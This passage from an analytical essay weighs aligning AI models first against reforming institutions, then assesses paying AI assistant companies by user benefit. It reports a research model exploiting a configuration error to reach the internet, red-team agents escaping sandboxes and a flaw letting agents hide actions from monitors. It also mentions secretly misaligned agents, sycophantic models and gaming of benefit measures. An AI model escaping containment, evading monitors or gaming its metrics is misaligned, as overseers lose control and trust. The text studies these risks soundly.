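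Douglas agrees that the plan fails if AI advances very fast, because the tools have to spread before the danger arrives. The plan also can't settle every conflict. Some people would accept a higher risk of disaster in exchange for faster medical research that might save their families, and others wouldn't. An AI mediator could help the two groups understand each other, but a government would still have to choose between them.

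## Whether to align models first and reform institutions later

The objection's last premise is that effort is scarce and should go where it changes outcomes most. Today's AI tools do little to speed up the slowest parts of a reform, but much better ones might. The *deferral argument* relies on that possibility. It holds that people should align models first because aligned, very capable AI will make institutions much easier to reform.

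### The case for waiting

A commenter on Casper's essay argues most directly for aligning models first. If people can control or align powerful AI, the commenter writes, the situation for coordination and institution building changes completely. If they can't, they lose their say in what happens, however good their institutions were. The commenter thinks people can solve most coordination problems by being smarter, and more honestly than in the past. The commenter cares whether institutions make good decisions, not whether the present ones survive.

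The commenter accepts that handing decisions over to AI is not a purely technical problem, but argues that people today would face only a limited set of problems, over a few decades at most, before more capable successors dealt with the rest. A failure to align a very powerful system might also be permanent, whereas people have often repaired bad institutions.

Casper suspects that the view relies on a small group taking control from normal institutions. He thinks this is unlikely and worries that people could use the idea to justify harmful actions. The commenter denies that the view relies on a takeover. Even without one, a company that expects its AI to repair society has a reason to build it first and to resist rules that would slow it down.

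The argument for waiting until more is known could also count against early technical work. Casper notes that past AI safety research agendas addressed challenges that bear only limited resemblance to today's. Someone who would postpone a law because AI will look different in five years should have similar doubts about some alignment research.

### Whether waiting saves time

The made-up reform in the last section took 48 months, including 16 for consultation, design and drafting. Suppose much better AI arrives after 36 months. The table shows when the reform would be finished, in months from today, under three plans.

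| Plan | AI makes only the first 16 months of work ten times faster | AI makes every step ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Start now and never use the new AI | 48 | 48 |
| Wait for the new AI, then start | 69.6 | 40.8 |
| Start now and use the new AI when it arrives | 48 | 37.2 |

Starting now is never slower than waiting, because reformers can adopt new tools partway through. How much time it saves depends on what AI can speed up. If AI can't speed up seeking consent or implementing the reform, an early start brings the reform forward by almost 22 months. If AI makes everything ten times faster, three years of early work saves less than four months, and those years might have been better spent on alignment.

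The commenter is therefore making a strong claim about politics as well as technology. Waiting is wise only if AI gets opponents to agree sooner and agencies to act sooner. There is little evidence so far that it can do either, though the tools researchers have tested are far weaker than the systems the commenter has in mind.

The table also depends on the assumption that early work is useful. If legislators in 2023 had written a law for the wrong risks, their successors might have had to repeal it before they could pass a better one.

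### Who would direct an aligned system

Even a very capable system needs someone to decide what it should aim for. Douglas raises this difficulty about replacing the Federal Reserve in *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*. One proposed solution is to align AI with principles that a fair process produces. Großmann (2026) discusses Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling's version of this proposal in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. He finds it more plausible than looking for a single correct set of values, but points out that someone must still define the fair process. That process would itself be an institution, because it would have to settle disagreements among millions of people in a way the losers will accept.

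Supporters of deferral can answer that nobody has to settle everything at the start. Developers could give the first powerful systems a modest goal, such as advising people honestly and obeying existing law, and those systems could then help people choose better goals. This is a good answer if many people have access to the advice and those in power follow it. But if only one company or government has access to the best system, it can instead ask the system to help it keep its position.

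People would also have to trust the adviser. A commenter on Douglas's post is hopeful about aligned AI that outperforms the best human negotiators, but notes that it may be hard to build AI that is "legibly not trying to subtly help their developers". Two governments might both refuse a mediator made by a company in one of their countries, even if it were fair. Douglas suggests testing weaker versions in advance to make later adoption easier, which would mean doing some of the institutional work before the powerful systems arrive.

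### Lock-in

Waiting to reform institutions is more dangerous if the arrangements in place when powerful AI arrives become very hard to change, a possibility known as *lock-in*. Pierson's account of path dependence explains how this ordinarily happens, as people build careers and businesses around existing rules. AI could make the effect much stronger because a government could keep copying an AI system with the same goals, whereas officials retire and soldiers sometimes refuse orders.

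In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AI with human-level abilities would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years. Their argument doesn't show that anyone is likely to try.

The United Nations Security Council is a milder case. The UN Charter of 1945 gave five countries permanent seats and a veto, and all five must ratify any amendment. The UN has since grown from 51 members to 193, and diplomats have proposed many reforms, but the same five seats are still the only permanent ones. The five countries understand the proposals well enough, but they would lose influence if one passed.

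The commenter on Casper's essay could reply that a cleverer negotiator would find a deal. If the winners gain more from a reform than the losers lose, they can in principle compensate the losers and still come out ahead. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), the economist Daron Acemoglu explained why such deals often fail. Once a ruler gives up power in return for future payments, the new rulers can stop paying, and the old ruler can no longer force them to continue. AI might help by making promises easier to monitor and enforce, but both sides would first have to give it the authority to enforce them.

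People's values may also change while reformers wait. Großmann calls it "performative target shift" when an AI system influences the preferences that people later use to judge it. For example, people who talk to AI assistants every day may gradually become more willing to let AI act on its own. If a government consults them in ten years about how much authority AI should have, their answers will partly reflect that influence. This weakens the idea that reformers can consult the public just as well later, though it doesn't necessarily mean people's judgment has been corrupted, since television and advertising have also changed people's values.

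Lock-in can be a reason against early reform too. Legislators who act before they understand a technology may entrench a bad rule along with the companies that profit from it. The risk of lock-in therefore supports reforms that keep choices open more strongly than it supports reform in general. Such reforms include laws that expire and limits on who may control the most powerful systems.

### What alignment research needs from institutions

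The deferral argument assumes that alignment can succeed while institutions stay roughly as they are. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, challenges this by arguing that the main obstacles to alignment research are structural and that useful progress depends on building institutional capacity. Leading developers hope to use AI to do alignment research, and the most ambitious version of their plan assumes instead that a lack of capability holds the research back, so safety work will speed up as AI becomes more dangerous. Some forecasters therefore expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of six to twelve months.

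*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes some of what that capacity might involve. Mainstream AI research mostly rewards good average results. Independent checks are limited, reports of uncertainty are shallow, and researchers gain little from publishing failures or attacking one another's claims. Alignment research has to consider the worst case, so it needs much more openness, several teams trying to break each result, and a culture that rewards scepticism.

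These habits would be hard to establish quickly. The EU needed eight months for an amendment that mostly postponed duties, which is longer than a six-month period. If alignment research needs outside teams with access to models, rules about what those teams may publish, and people willing to act on bad news, most of this has to exist before the critical period begins.

OpenAI's experience this autumn illustrates the need for outside checks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One would have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. More intelligent agents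 would not obviously have helped, since the monitoring was meant to watch the agents themselves.

The best evidence for aligning models first is the study by Chen and colleagues, in which AI agents reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour. The agents needed only a set of tests, computing power and an evaluator they couldn't control, without any reform of science or government. But the researchers checked only mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following for damage to general abilities, so other abilities may have suffered. They also note that people have to keep revising the tests for each model, because the tasks become too easy as models improve.

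The blog version of the study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, while the paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The deferral argument also depends on mitigating failures that are not well characterized. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* explains why that is harder. The plan is for each generation of agents to help assess whether the next is safe, and eventually to take over most of the research. Before each handover, people need a trustworthy estimate of the chance that the new agents are secretly pursuing other goals. If the new agents will also do alignment research, people need to know whether anyone will be able to assess it. An early mistake could therefore make later estimates unreliable even if no agent tries to deceive anyone.

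The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about part of this work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he compares much alignment research to biology, physics and computer science, where people have a decent record of judging results. He expects companies to have commercial reasons to work out how to check automated science, and thinks similar alignment research will benefit. He is less confident about work that resembles philosophy or forecasting, where people have a worse record.

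Großmann doubts that "first align, then reform" is possible, because nobody may ever be able to say that alignment is finished. He cites proofs that no general method can certify that every sufficiently complex AI system will behave well on every possible input. He acknowledges that these are worst-case results, and they don't prevent researchers from verifying a restricted system. A supporter of deferring reform can also reply that alignment, like aircraft safety, only has to be good enough. Großmann answers that rare failures add up at scale. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 had asked one question a week and one answer in a million had been dangerous, ChatGPT would have given 500 dangerous answers every week.

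He adds that alignment may not carry over from one system to many. He cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues (2026) with models trained to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Groups of these models did better on business goals than single models but worse on ethical criteria. None of the experiments he cites shows that the individual models were perfectly aligned. Still, companies already use agents in groups, so they need rules for those groups now.

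Most of these needs are small compared with what joint redesign proposes. Someone who favors deferring institutional reform could accept all of them, fund more evaluators and still ignore markets and governments. The argument from research capacity therefore supports the modest version of joint redesign but gives very little support to the strong one.

### Complements or substitutes

How people should divide their effort depends on whether work on models and work on institutions are complements or substitutes. They are *complements* if a good outcome requires both to succeed, which is roughly Byrnes's view, and *substitutes* if either is enough:

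chance if both must succeed = models × institutions

chance if either is enough = 1 − (1 − models) × (1 − institutions)

In the earlier illustration, models had an 80% chance of success and institutions 20%. Suppose that the two are independent and that one unit of effort, perhaps a hundred people working for a year, adds either four percentage points to the models' chance or one point to the institutions'. These numbers are also illustrative. The last two rows of the table lower the models' starting chance to 50%.

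| Assumption | Chance of a good outcome before the effort | Gain from work on models | Gain from work on institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must succeed | 16% | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
| Either is enough | 84% | 3.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Both must succeed, models at 50% | 10% | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
| Either is enough, models at 50% | 60% | 3.2 points | 0.5 points |

If alignment and institutional reform must both succeed, work on institutions does as much good as work on models, even though models are four times easier to improve. This is because institutions are more likely to fail, and better models achieve little when they do. If either success is enough, work on models does sixteen times as much good as work on institutions. If alignment is less certain than many people assume, work on models does more good in both cases.

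Few people can be sure whether success with both models and institutions is necessary or either would be enough. If model work is four times as tractable, any chance that either would be enough favours working on models. If institutional work added two points instead of one, someone would need to be about 78% confident that both are necessary to prefer institutional work.

The table also leaves out the deferral argument's main claim, that the chance of successful institutional reform depends on whether AI is aligned. Suppose both are necessary, but aligned AI raises the chance of successful reform from 20% to 70% without any extra effort. The chance of a good outcome is then 56%. A unit of work on models adds 2.8 percentage points and a unit of work on institutions adds only 0.8, so aligning models first is clearly better.

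*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* suggests a dependence in the other direction. With the 20% figure, suppose a unit of institutional work also improves alignment research enough to add two points to the chance of aligning models. That unit then adds 1.2 points to the chance of a good outcome, against 0.8 for direct work on models. If both claims are true, direct work on models adds slightly more, 2.8 points against 2.2.

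The central disagreement is about how much aligned AI would improve institutions by itself. The commenter on Casper's essay expects a large improvement, while the Security Council example suggests that the hardest cases would barely change. Nobody has observed institutions with access to such AI, so any estimate, whether 20% or 70%, is little more than a guess.

Douglas considers his plan for better collective reasoning very hard, but "not obviously harder than aligning powerful AIs and likely complementary". He also thinks society may need some of that improvement anyway to handle transformative AI well. Effort isn't fully interchangeable between technical and institutional work. An engineer who moves from training models to drafting laws may lose most of their usefulness, so tractability estimates matter more for donors and people early in their careers.

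### Slowing AI down

Another way to close the gap in speed between AI and institutions is to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei called for "an extra year or two". If an AI harm would otherwise occur in June 2027, the EU's duties for listed high-risk uses would come six months too late. If slowing AI delayed the harm by a year, those duties would take effect six months before it. The duties for AI in regulated products would need a two-year delay.

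If slowing AI delayed a harm from June 2028 to June 2030, a new law begun in June 2026 and moving at the AI Act's pace would still come fifteen months too late. If AI also shortened the lawmaking process by 30%, as in the last section's generous case, the law would come four months before the harm. Slowing AI and speeding up reform could therefore together get the law in place in time, even though neither would be enough alone.

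More time would help alignment research too. Carlsmith thinks restraint in building more capable systems, backed by norms and laws, matters even if AI automates that research. Someone who wants to align models first may therefore need institutions to restrain AI development in the meantime.

#### What companies have done alone

OpenAI has paused some of its most advanced work twice since the attack on Hugging Face. The first pause, in August, lasted two weeks. Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports that the largest planned training run stayed on hold afterwards, while smaller runs continued so the company could test its new safeguards.

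The second pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October. It offers the fairly narrow assurance that it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

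A company can therefore stop quickly, without a law or a treaty, and do useful work while it waits. But the two pauses lasted 25 days in total, about a tenth of the time the EU needed for its fast amendment. OpenAI announced the second restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, and by mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The company decided when each pause began, what it had to fix and whether it had fixed it.

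The new monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pauses did. According to Profile.ru, OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored models use. A year of work would take 14.4 months if computing power were the only limit and all of the company's work needed this monitoring. But OpenAI can buy more chips, and much of its work probably needs less monitoring.

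#### Whether rivals could slow down together

A longer delay would need several companies to agree. A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, asks why agreement shouldn't be "fairly tractable" for the people who run them. It describes them as powerful, rich and clever, and notes that one was on a world champion team in the board game Diplomacy. They would also need China's leader to cooperate, and the post asks whether anyone has shown that reason or incentives couldn't persuade him. These questions are fair because people often call a mutual pause impossible before anyone has seriously tried to negotiate one.

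But Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge, that a company loses by pausing alone, would apply here too. Suppose that a company values a shared pause at 4, racing while everyone else pauses at 3, a race among all of them at 2, and pausing while others race at 0. If *p* is the chance that all the others pause, and any failure leads to a full race, pausing is the better choice when

4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

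which means that *p* has to be more than two-thirds. With four independent rivals, a company would need to be just over 90% confident in each of them. Promises alone are unlikely to provide that much confidence, so the companies would need inspectors or some other way to check. A company that values winning the race above a shared pause would need penalties as well.

Slowing AI therefore requires institutions to act, so the tractability objection applies to it. An agreement between competitors to limit their work might also break US antitrust law unless officials allowed it. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused.

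Rivals have sometimes agreed to limit an arms race. In November 1921, the main naval powers met in Washington to end an expensive race to build battleships. Less than three months later, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty that limited their fleets and stopped most new battleship building for ten years. All five wanted to save money, and battleships took years to build and were hard to hide. The treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, so the navies built more of those. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the limits ended two years later.

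A similar agreement on AI would be easiest to check if it covered very large training runs, which need huge data centres and a lot of electricity. Companies could then put more effort into improving algorithms or getting more from existing models, much as the navies turned to cruisers. But the agreement would need only a few signatories at first, and they wouldn't have to agree on what people value. It would require far less institutional change than aligning every layer of society, and even if it eventually failed, it could provide the year or two that slower reforms need.

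## A worked assessment: paying AI assistant companies for user benefit

Paying AI companies according to how much they benefit their users is the easiest institutional proposal in *Full-Stack Alignment* to test on a small scale. It needs a contract and some willing customers, but no new law.

An AI-enabled *market intermediary* would act for thousands of people who use the same kind of product. It would ask them what they want, negotiate one contract for them all, and later check whether they got it. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, Joe Edelman gives the example of 10,000 people who use Claude for learning or personal growth. The intermediary would offer to pay Anthropic more than these users' usual subscription fees if they made progress and less if they didn't. Anthropic's existing sales team for business customers could handle the offer.

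The Meaning Alignment Institute's June 2025 essay *Market Intermediaries* explains the steps using car repair. The intermediary interviews drivers and learns, for example, that some care more about how long a car lasts than how it looks. It groups drivers with similar needs, and garages bid for each group with a minimum and a maximum price. A garage confident in its work can accept a low minimum in return for a high maximum. The intermediary assigns groups to garages based on their bids and past results, checks months later how the cars are running, and pays accordingly. Since garages wait for part of their money, a lender or insurer covers them in the meantime.

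The Institute wants this arrangement to correct four market failures. Companies charge for things easy to count, such as hours or subscriptions, because benefit is expensive to measure. Individual customers can't negotiate, even with an AI agent to help, because no large company will write a separate contract for someone who pays $20. Companies also know more than customers about what their products do, and they choose the figures that everyone looks at. One person's benefit often depends on other people, as when friends go to a concert together, but contracts cover each person separately. An intermediary would use AI to measure benefit cheaply, bargain on behalf of a large group, keep its own records and write contracts that cover several people at once.

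The diagnosis fits some AI assistants better than others. AI companies still usually charge by subscription or by the token (a word or part of a word), according to *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026). *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) points out that charging by the token rewards long-winded answers, while a flat subscription rewards spending less on quality. A subscriber who stays an extra hour adds to the company's computing bill but brings in no extra revenue that month. Engagement matters to the company mainly because engaged subscribers renew and engaged free users see more advertising.

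Edelman and colleagues leave open how users and companies should divide the risk when a benefit is uncertain and takes years to appear. A reader of the Institute's essay raises the related difficulty that a gym can't make its members exercise. The Institute notes that payment by results is common only where both sides can measure the benefit, verify it cheaply and start with similar information, as when airlines pay for some engine maintenance by the flying hour. It expects AI to create these conditions in many more markets.

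### What became of the first pilot

The Institute planned to test an intermediary with 200 people in the summer of 2025, though for social events rather than AI assistants. It requested $190,000 over six months in its funding proposal, *LLM Market Intermediaries*. A language model would interview the participants about their social lives and then spend $100 per person on events and activities. The organisers would receive the money only if participants reported a meaningful experience. A control group would spend its own money as usual.

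The Meaning Alignment Institute's *AI-driven market alternatives for a post-AGI world* gave an earlier budget of $185,000, including $20,000 for the AI system to allocate according to participants' unmet needs. The Institute later reported there that the project was funded and well under way. In August 2025, its *Looking for testers for a Social App* asked for volunteers to try an app that suggests activities for friends. The Institute planned to add contracts once the app worked well. It does not appear to have published any results from the 200-person trial, so nobody yet knows whether suppliers would accept such contracts.

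### What earlier payments for results achieved

For about two decades, Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, has tried paying hospitals partly by results. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* summarises a 2009 study by Ryan, who found no evidence that an early voluntary scheme significantly reduced deaths within 30 days. A national programme followed in 2012. *Measuring the State Dependence Effect in Hospital Payment Adjustment* reports that Figueroa and colleagues compared hospitals in that programme with 1,348 ineligible hospitals and found no significant difference in trends in deaths from heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. *Combined impact of Medicare's hospital pay for performance programs* examined three such programmes together in 14 states and found no consistent improvement.

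Small incentives may be one reason. The national programme put 1% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments at risk, and later 2%. England tried a much larger incentive in 2004, when about a quarter of family doctors' income began to depend on meeting targets. *Effects of Pay for Performance on the Quality of Primary Care in England* (Campbell et al., 2009) found that care for asthma and diabetes at first improved faster than before. Progress slowed once practices had reached the targets, and some aspects of care that earned no bonus got worse.

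Changes in record-keeping can also look like success. Medicare began to penalise hospitals for high readmission rates in 2012, and the rates fell. But at about the same time, new billing rules let hospitals list more diagnoses for each patient, which made patients look sicker and risk-adjusted readmission rates look lower. Ody and colleagues (2019) estimated that the true improvement was about half as large as it had seemed.

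*Social impact bonds* come closer to the proposed contract. Private investors pay for a social programme, and the government repays them with a profit only if the programme meets its targets. The first took about 18 months to arrange and began in 2010, when investors put £5 million into support for men leaving Peterborough prison in England. Reconvictions were 9% lower than among similar prisoners elsewhere, exceeding the 7.5% target, and the investors had made a profit by 2017. But the government had cut the scheme short because a national probation reform was about to offer similar help to everyone.

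Other bonds went less well. In New York, Goldman Sachs lent $7.2 million for therapy for teenagers in the Rikers Island jail. Evaluators found no effect on reoffending, and the programme ended in 2015. Bloomberg Philanthropies had guaranteed most of the loan, so the bank lost only $1.2 million. In Utah, Goldman Sachs received a payment for each child who attended a preschool programme and then didn't need special education. Of 110 children whose vocabulary test scores suggested they were likely to need it, only one did. Critics said most of the 110 would never have needed it anyway, and the contract had no control group to test this.

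The closest current parallel is Medicare's ten-year ACCESS model, which started in July 2026. Companies that use technology to treat long-term illnesses receive the full fee only if enough patients improve. TechTarget's *CMS taps Verily, Noom, 150+ others to participate in ACCESS model* lists Slingshot AI, which makes a therapy chatbot, among the first companies to join. The fees are similar to the price of an AI subscription, at $7.50 to $35 per patient per month according to Mondaq's *CMS ACCESS Model*.

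CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* sets out the terms. Medicare holds back half of the fee for twelve months. In the first year, a company receives the full fee if at least 50% of its patients meet their targets. Below that,

share of the full fee = share of patients who meet their targets ÷ 50%

so a company with 40% receives 80% of the fee. No company loses more than half. For depression and anxiety, patients report their own symptoms on standard questionnaires.

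The targets compare patients with their own starting point, which repeats part of Utah's mistake. People often seek help when they feel worst, and many would feel better a year later without treatment. Medicare randomly assigns some people to a control group, so it will be able to separate this improvement from the effect of treatment in its evaluation, but the companies' fees don't depend on that comparison. The formula also counts only patients who complete the twelve months, so a company could gain if patients who are doing badly drop out, although Medicare limits the reasons for removing anyone.

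### Assessing a pilot with 10,000 users

The following illustration uses invented prices for one AI assistant company.

| | Per user each month | 10,000 users each month |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $20 | $200,000 |
| Part that depends on results (30%) | $6 | $60,000 |
| Measurement | $3 | $30,000 |

The pilot would change a contract, and Williamson places contracts among the arrangements that take one to ten years to change. The users, the intermediary and one company would have to agree, but no regulator or rival would, and no shareholder vote would be needed. Users would also have to decide whether the intermediary could read their conversations or only ask them questions.

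The company's consent is the hardest to get. If measurement came out of the $20, the company would receive at most $17 from each user. The intermediary would therefore have to offer a bonus, as Edelman suggests. If it paid $26 for good results and $14 for bad ones, a company that expected to succeed half the time would still earn $20 on average. If the company did succeed, the payment and measurement together would cost up to $29 per user. Over six months, that is $540,000 more than the ordinary subscriptions, an amount a charitable foundation could afford.

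A large company might still refuse because the sums are so small. Payments for good and bad results would differ by $120,000 a month, so a change that raised the company's chance of success by 20 percentage points would be worth $24,000 a month. ChatGPT had 50,000 times as many weekly users in 2025 as the pilot would have. OpenAI might write new instructions for the pilot's users, but it would be very unlikely to train a new model for them. A small company that builds its assistant on someone else's model would have more reason to take part.

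#### The smallest useful trial

The trial has to be large enough to tell a real benefit from luck. Researchers usually express a benefit in *standard deviations*, which measure how much people differ. If the average user scores 60 out of 100 on a wellbeing questionnaire and about two-thirds score between 40 and 80, the standard deviation is roughly 20 points. A benefit of 0.1 standard deviations is then two points. *Power* is the chance that a trial will detect a benefit that really exists. For 80% power, and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference,

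users needed in each group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (benefit in standard deviations)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| True benefit (standard deviations) | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 6,300 |
| 0.1 | about 1,600 |
| 0.2 | about 400 |
| 0.37 | about 115 |

The intermediary could choose 1,600 of the 10,000 users at random to keep the ordinary product, and compare them with 1,600 who received the new version. If it measured only those 3,200 people, the monthly cost would fall from $30,000 to $9,600, or about 5% of revenue. If only 60% answered the final questions, it would need about 2,700 people in each group. The Institute's trial was much smaller, and even with another 200 people as controls, it would have had 80% power only for benefits of about 0.28 standard deviations or more.

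A benefit of 0.1 standard deviations may be too much to hope for. Allcott and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks, and their wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. Changing an assistant's behaviour affects someone's life much less than giving up Facebook does. If the change raised wellbeing by half as much, the trial would need more than 12,000 users, and the intermediary doesn't have that many.

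Learning would be easier to detect. Nickow and colleagues (2020) reviewed 96 experiments on tutoring for schoolchildren and found an average gain of 0.37 standard deviations. Those tutors were people, so an AI assistant may achieve less. Still, a few hundred language learners and a standard test could be enough for a first trial. Success would show that a company can accept payment by results, but it would provide little evidence about whether anyone can measure meaningful connection, the example that full-stack alignment began with.

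The intermediary could also reduce the cost of each check. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment by Saig and colleagues, who wanted an AI service to use its best model even when the customer couldn't see which model it had used. Under their contract, the customer first checks the length of an answer, which costs nothing, and pays for a closer inspection only if the answer is short. This left the customer 14% better off than under the best simpler contract. But the inspection was of the quality of answers, which is much easier to judge than whether someone's life has improved.

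#### Time, reversal and signs of failure

The ACCESS model started seven months after Medicare announced it, and its first patients will finish their twelve months in July 2027. A private pilot might need six months of negotiation, six months of use and three months of analysis. A company could change its assistant as soon as it signed, but nobody would know whether users had benefited until more than a year after negotiations began. That is soon enough for a harm that continues year after year, such as wasted time.

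The pilot is easy to reverse while it is small, because the contract can expire after six months and users then return to their usual subscription. On the earlier questions about control, the pilot does nearly as well as work on a model, since the intermediary can test it on a few thousand people, change one term at a time and end it if necessary.

The greatest danger is that the company improves the measurements without helping users. An AI assistant talks to its users every day and can shape how they describe their own lives. Users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, and El and Zou's models became less truthful when trained to win an audience's approval. Training an assistant to produce good results in an intermediary's interviews with users could have the same effect. The intermediary should therefore also collect results that the assistant can't easily influence, such as test scores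 or the opinions of friends, and keep some of its questions secret from the company.

The parties should agree in advance on what would count as failure. The clearest sign would be that the answers that determine payment rise while the secret ones don't. The pilot would also have failed if the two groups didn't differ, if users in the new version left more often, or if the company declined to renew after earning the bonus. Even a fair contract will sometimes award or withhold the bonus wrongly. If payment depends on a statistically significant difference with 1,600 users in each group, a company whose product has a true benefit of 0.1 will miss its bonus one time in five, and one whose product has a true benefit of 0.05 will still collect it 29% of the time. Paying in proportion to the measured difference would make both errors smaller.

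The tractability objection has little force against a pilot of this kind, which is quick, cheap and reversible and needs only one company to agree. If every company refused, the intermediary could still buy subscriptions to two existing assistants, randomly assign each volunteer to one of them and publish which one helped more.

### Spreading the contract against rivals that sell engagement

The objection begins to bite when the contract has to spread, because companies that do well from engagement can simply decline. Those that sign first will probably be the ones whose products already help people. For the contract to compete,

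extra benefit to users > cost of measurement + income the company gives up

where all three are in dollars a month. If a rival earned $4 more per user by keeping people on its app, users would have to value the extra benefit at $7 with full measurement, or about $5 with sampling. They would have to pay this for an improvement that they can't easily see, since they need the intermediary partly because they can't judge the product themselves. Most people who use AI assistants pay nothing, so for them there is no subscription to put at risk.

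Partial success might not change much either. If a tenth of a company's customers joined and 30% of their payments depended on results, only 3% of the company's subscription revenue would be at risk. Putting a similar share, 2%, at risk failed to reduce deaths in American hospitals. Comparing the improved version with the ordinary product also gives the company a reason to withhold improvements from other customers, since giving them to everyone would eliminate the difference between the groups and therefore the bonus. The intermediary could remove this incentive by keeping the control group on an old version, but only for as long as those users accepted it.

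Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen think that if AI companies compete mainly on performance, they may keep charging for computing power, and that if a few companies dominate, only customers with enough market power will be able to negotiate payment by results. An intermediary is meant to give ordinary users that power, but it would first have to recruit a great many of them. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen also think payment by results could spread because customers like it, and they note that Amazon already recommends it to businesses that buy AI services. One example is a fee for each successful hire, which a business can count without asking anyone about their values.

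Social impact bonds suggest that these payments will spread slowly, since governments and investors have started only a few hundred such bonds since 2010. ACCESS is growing faster. More than 150 organisations joined the first round, and Medicare will add conditions such as lung disease and tobacco addiction in 2027, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*. Several large private insurers have promised to adopt similar payments. But Medicare could offer companies millions of patients they had largely been unable to reach, whereas an intermediary would be asking AI companies to accept new terms for customers they already have.

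Even Medicare's position has limits. Barr (2026), in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act*, argues that a significant reason for the mixed record of such schemes is that many doctors and hospitals lack the systems to measure results. PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), a summary of a workshop with insurers, developers and officials, concludes that existing forms of pay-for-performance give too little incentive to adopt clinical AI. The most plausible route for AI assistants is therefore through employers, insurers, schools and governments that already buy for many people. They could add a clause tying payment to results when they renew a contract. But they would pay for the results they want, and an employer may care more about output than about whether its staff flourish.

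### Realigning an economy

Beyond better AI subscriptions, the Institute's essay imagines intermediaries in the markets for labour and computer chips, and eventually a "meaning economy" in which people do only work they find meaningful. It argues that intermediaries can fundamentally realign markets without state intervention. On the podcast, Edelman suggests replacing consumer and investment markets with something that understands what people value. He thinks destructive competition, such as the race to put more sugar in breakfast cereal, arises largely because markets poorly reflect what people value.

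That explanation covers only some of the harm. An intermediary could help a parent who regrets buying sugary cereal, because the purchase didn't fit the parent's values. But markets also create externalities, even when buyers get exactly what they value. The Institute lists AI arms races among the problems it wants to solve, yet the laboratories and governments that buy AI chips know what they want. An intermediary can write a contract for a group of friends who have all joined, but not for everyone a dangerous AI system might harm, since most of those people haven't joined.

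If the plan worked, it would also create a powerful new institution. Whoever decides how to measure benefit for millions of people would influence what companies build and perhaps how people think about their own lives. The Institute proposes audited nonprofit intermediaries that compete with one another and open their methods to inspection. Yet Oliver Klingefjord, who co-wrote the essay, has also written that the team plans a for-profit spin-out, which it wants to protect from bad incentives. Edelman accepts that an intermediary could gain too much power or fall into the wrong hands. He says the team has several safeguards in mind but doesn't know whether they will work.

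At this scale the objection is strong. Investors, employers and governments would all have to accept a new measure of value, many of them would lose from the change, and a mistake would be hard to reverse once businesses had organised around the measure. A successful pilot would be weak evidence that any of this was possible, because the people who game and resist a system mostly appear once more money is involved. The Institute's funding application acknowledged that a test with 200 people would not include "bad actors, system-gamers, arbitrageurs".
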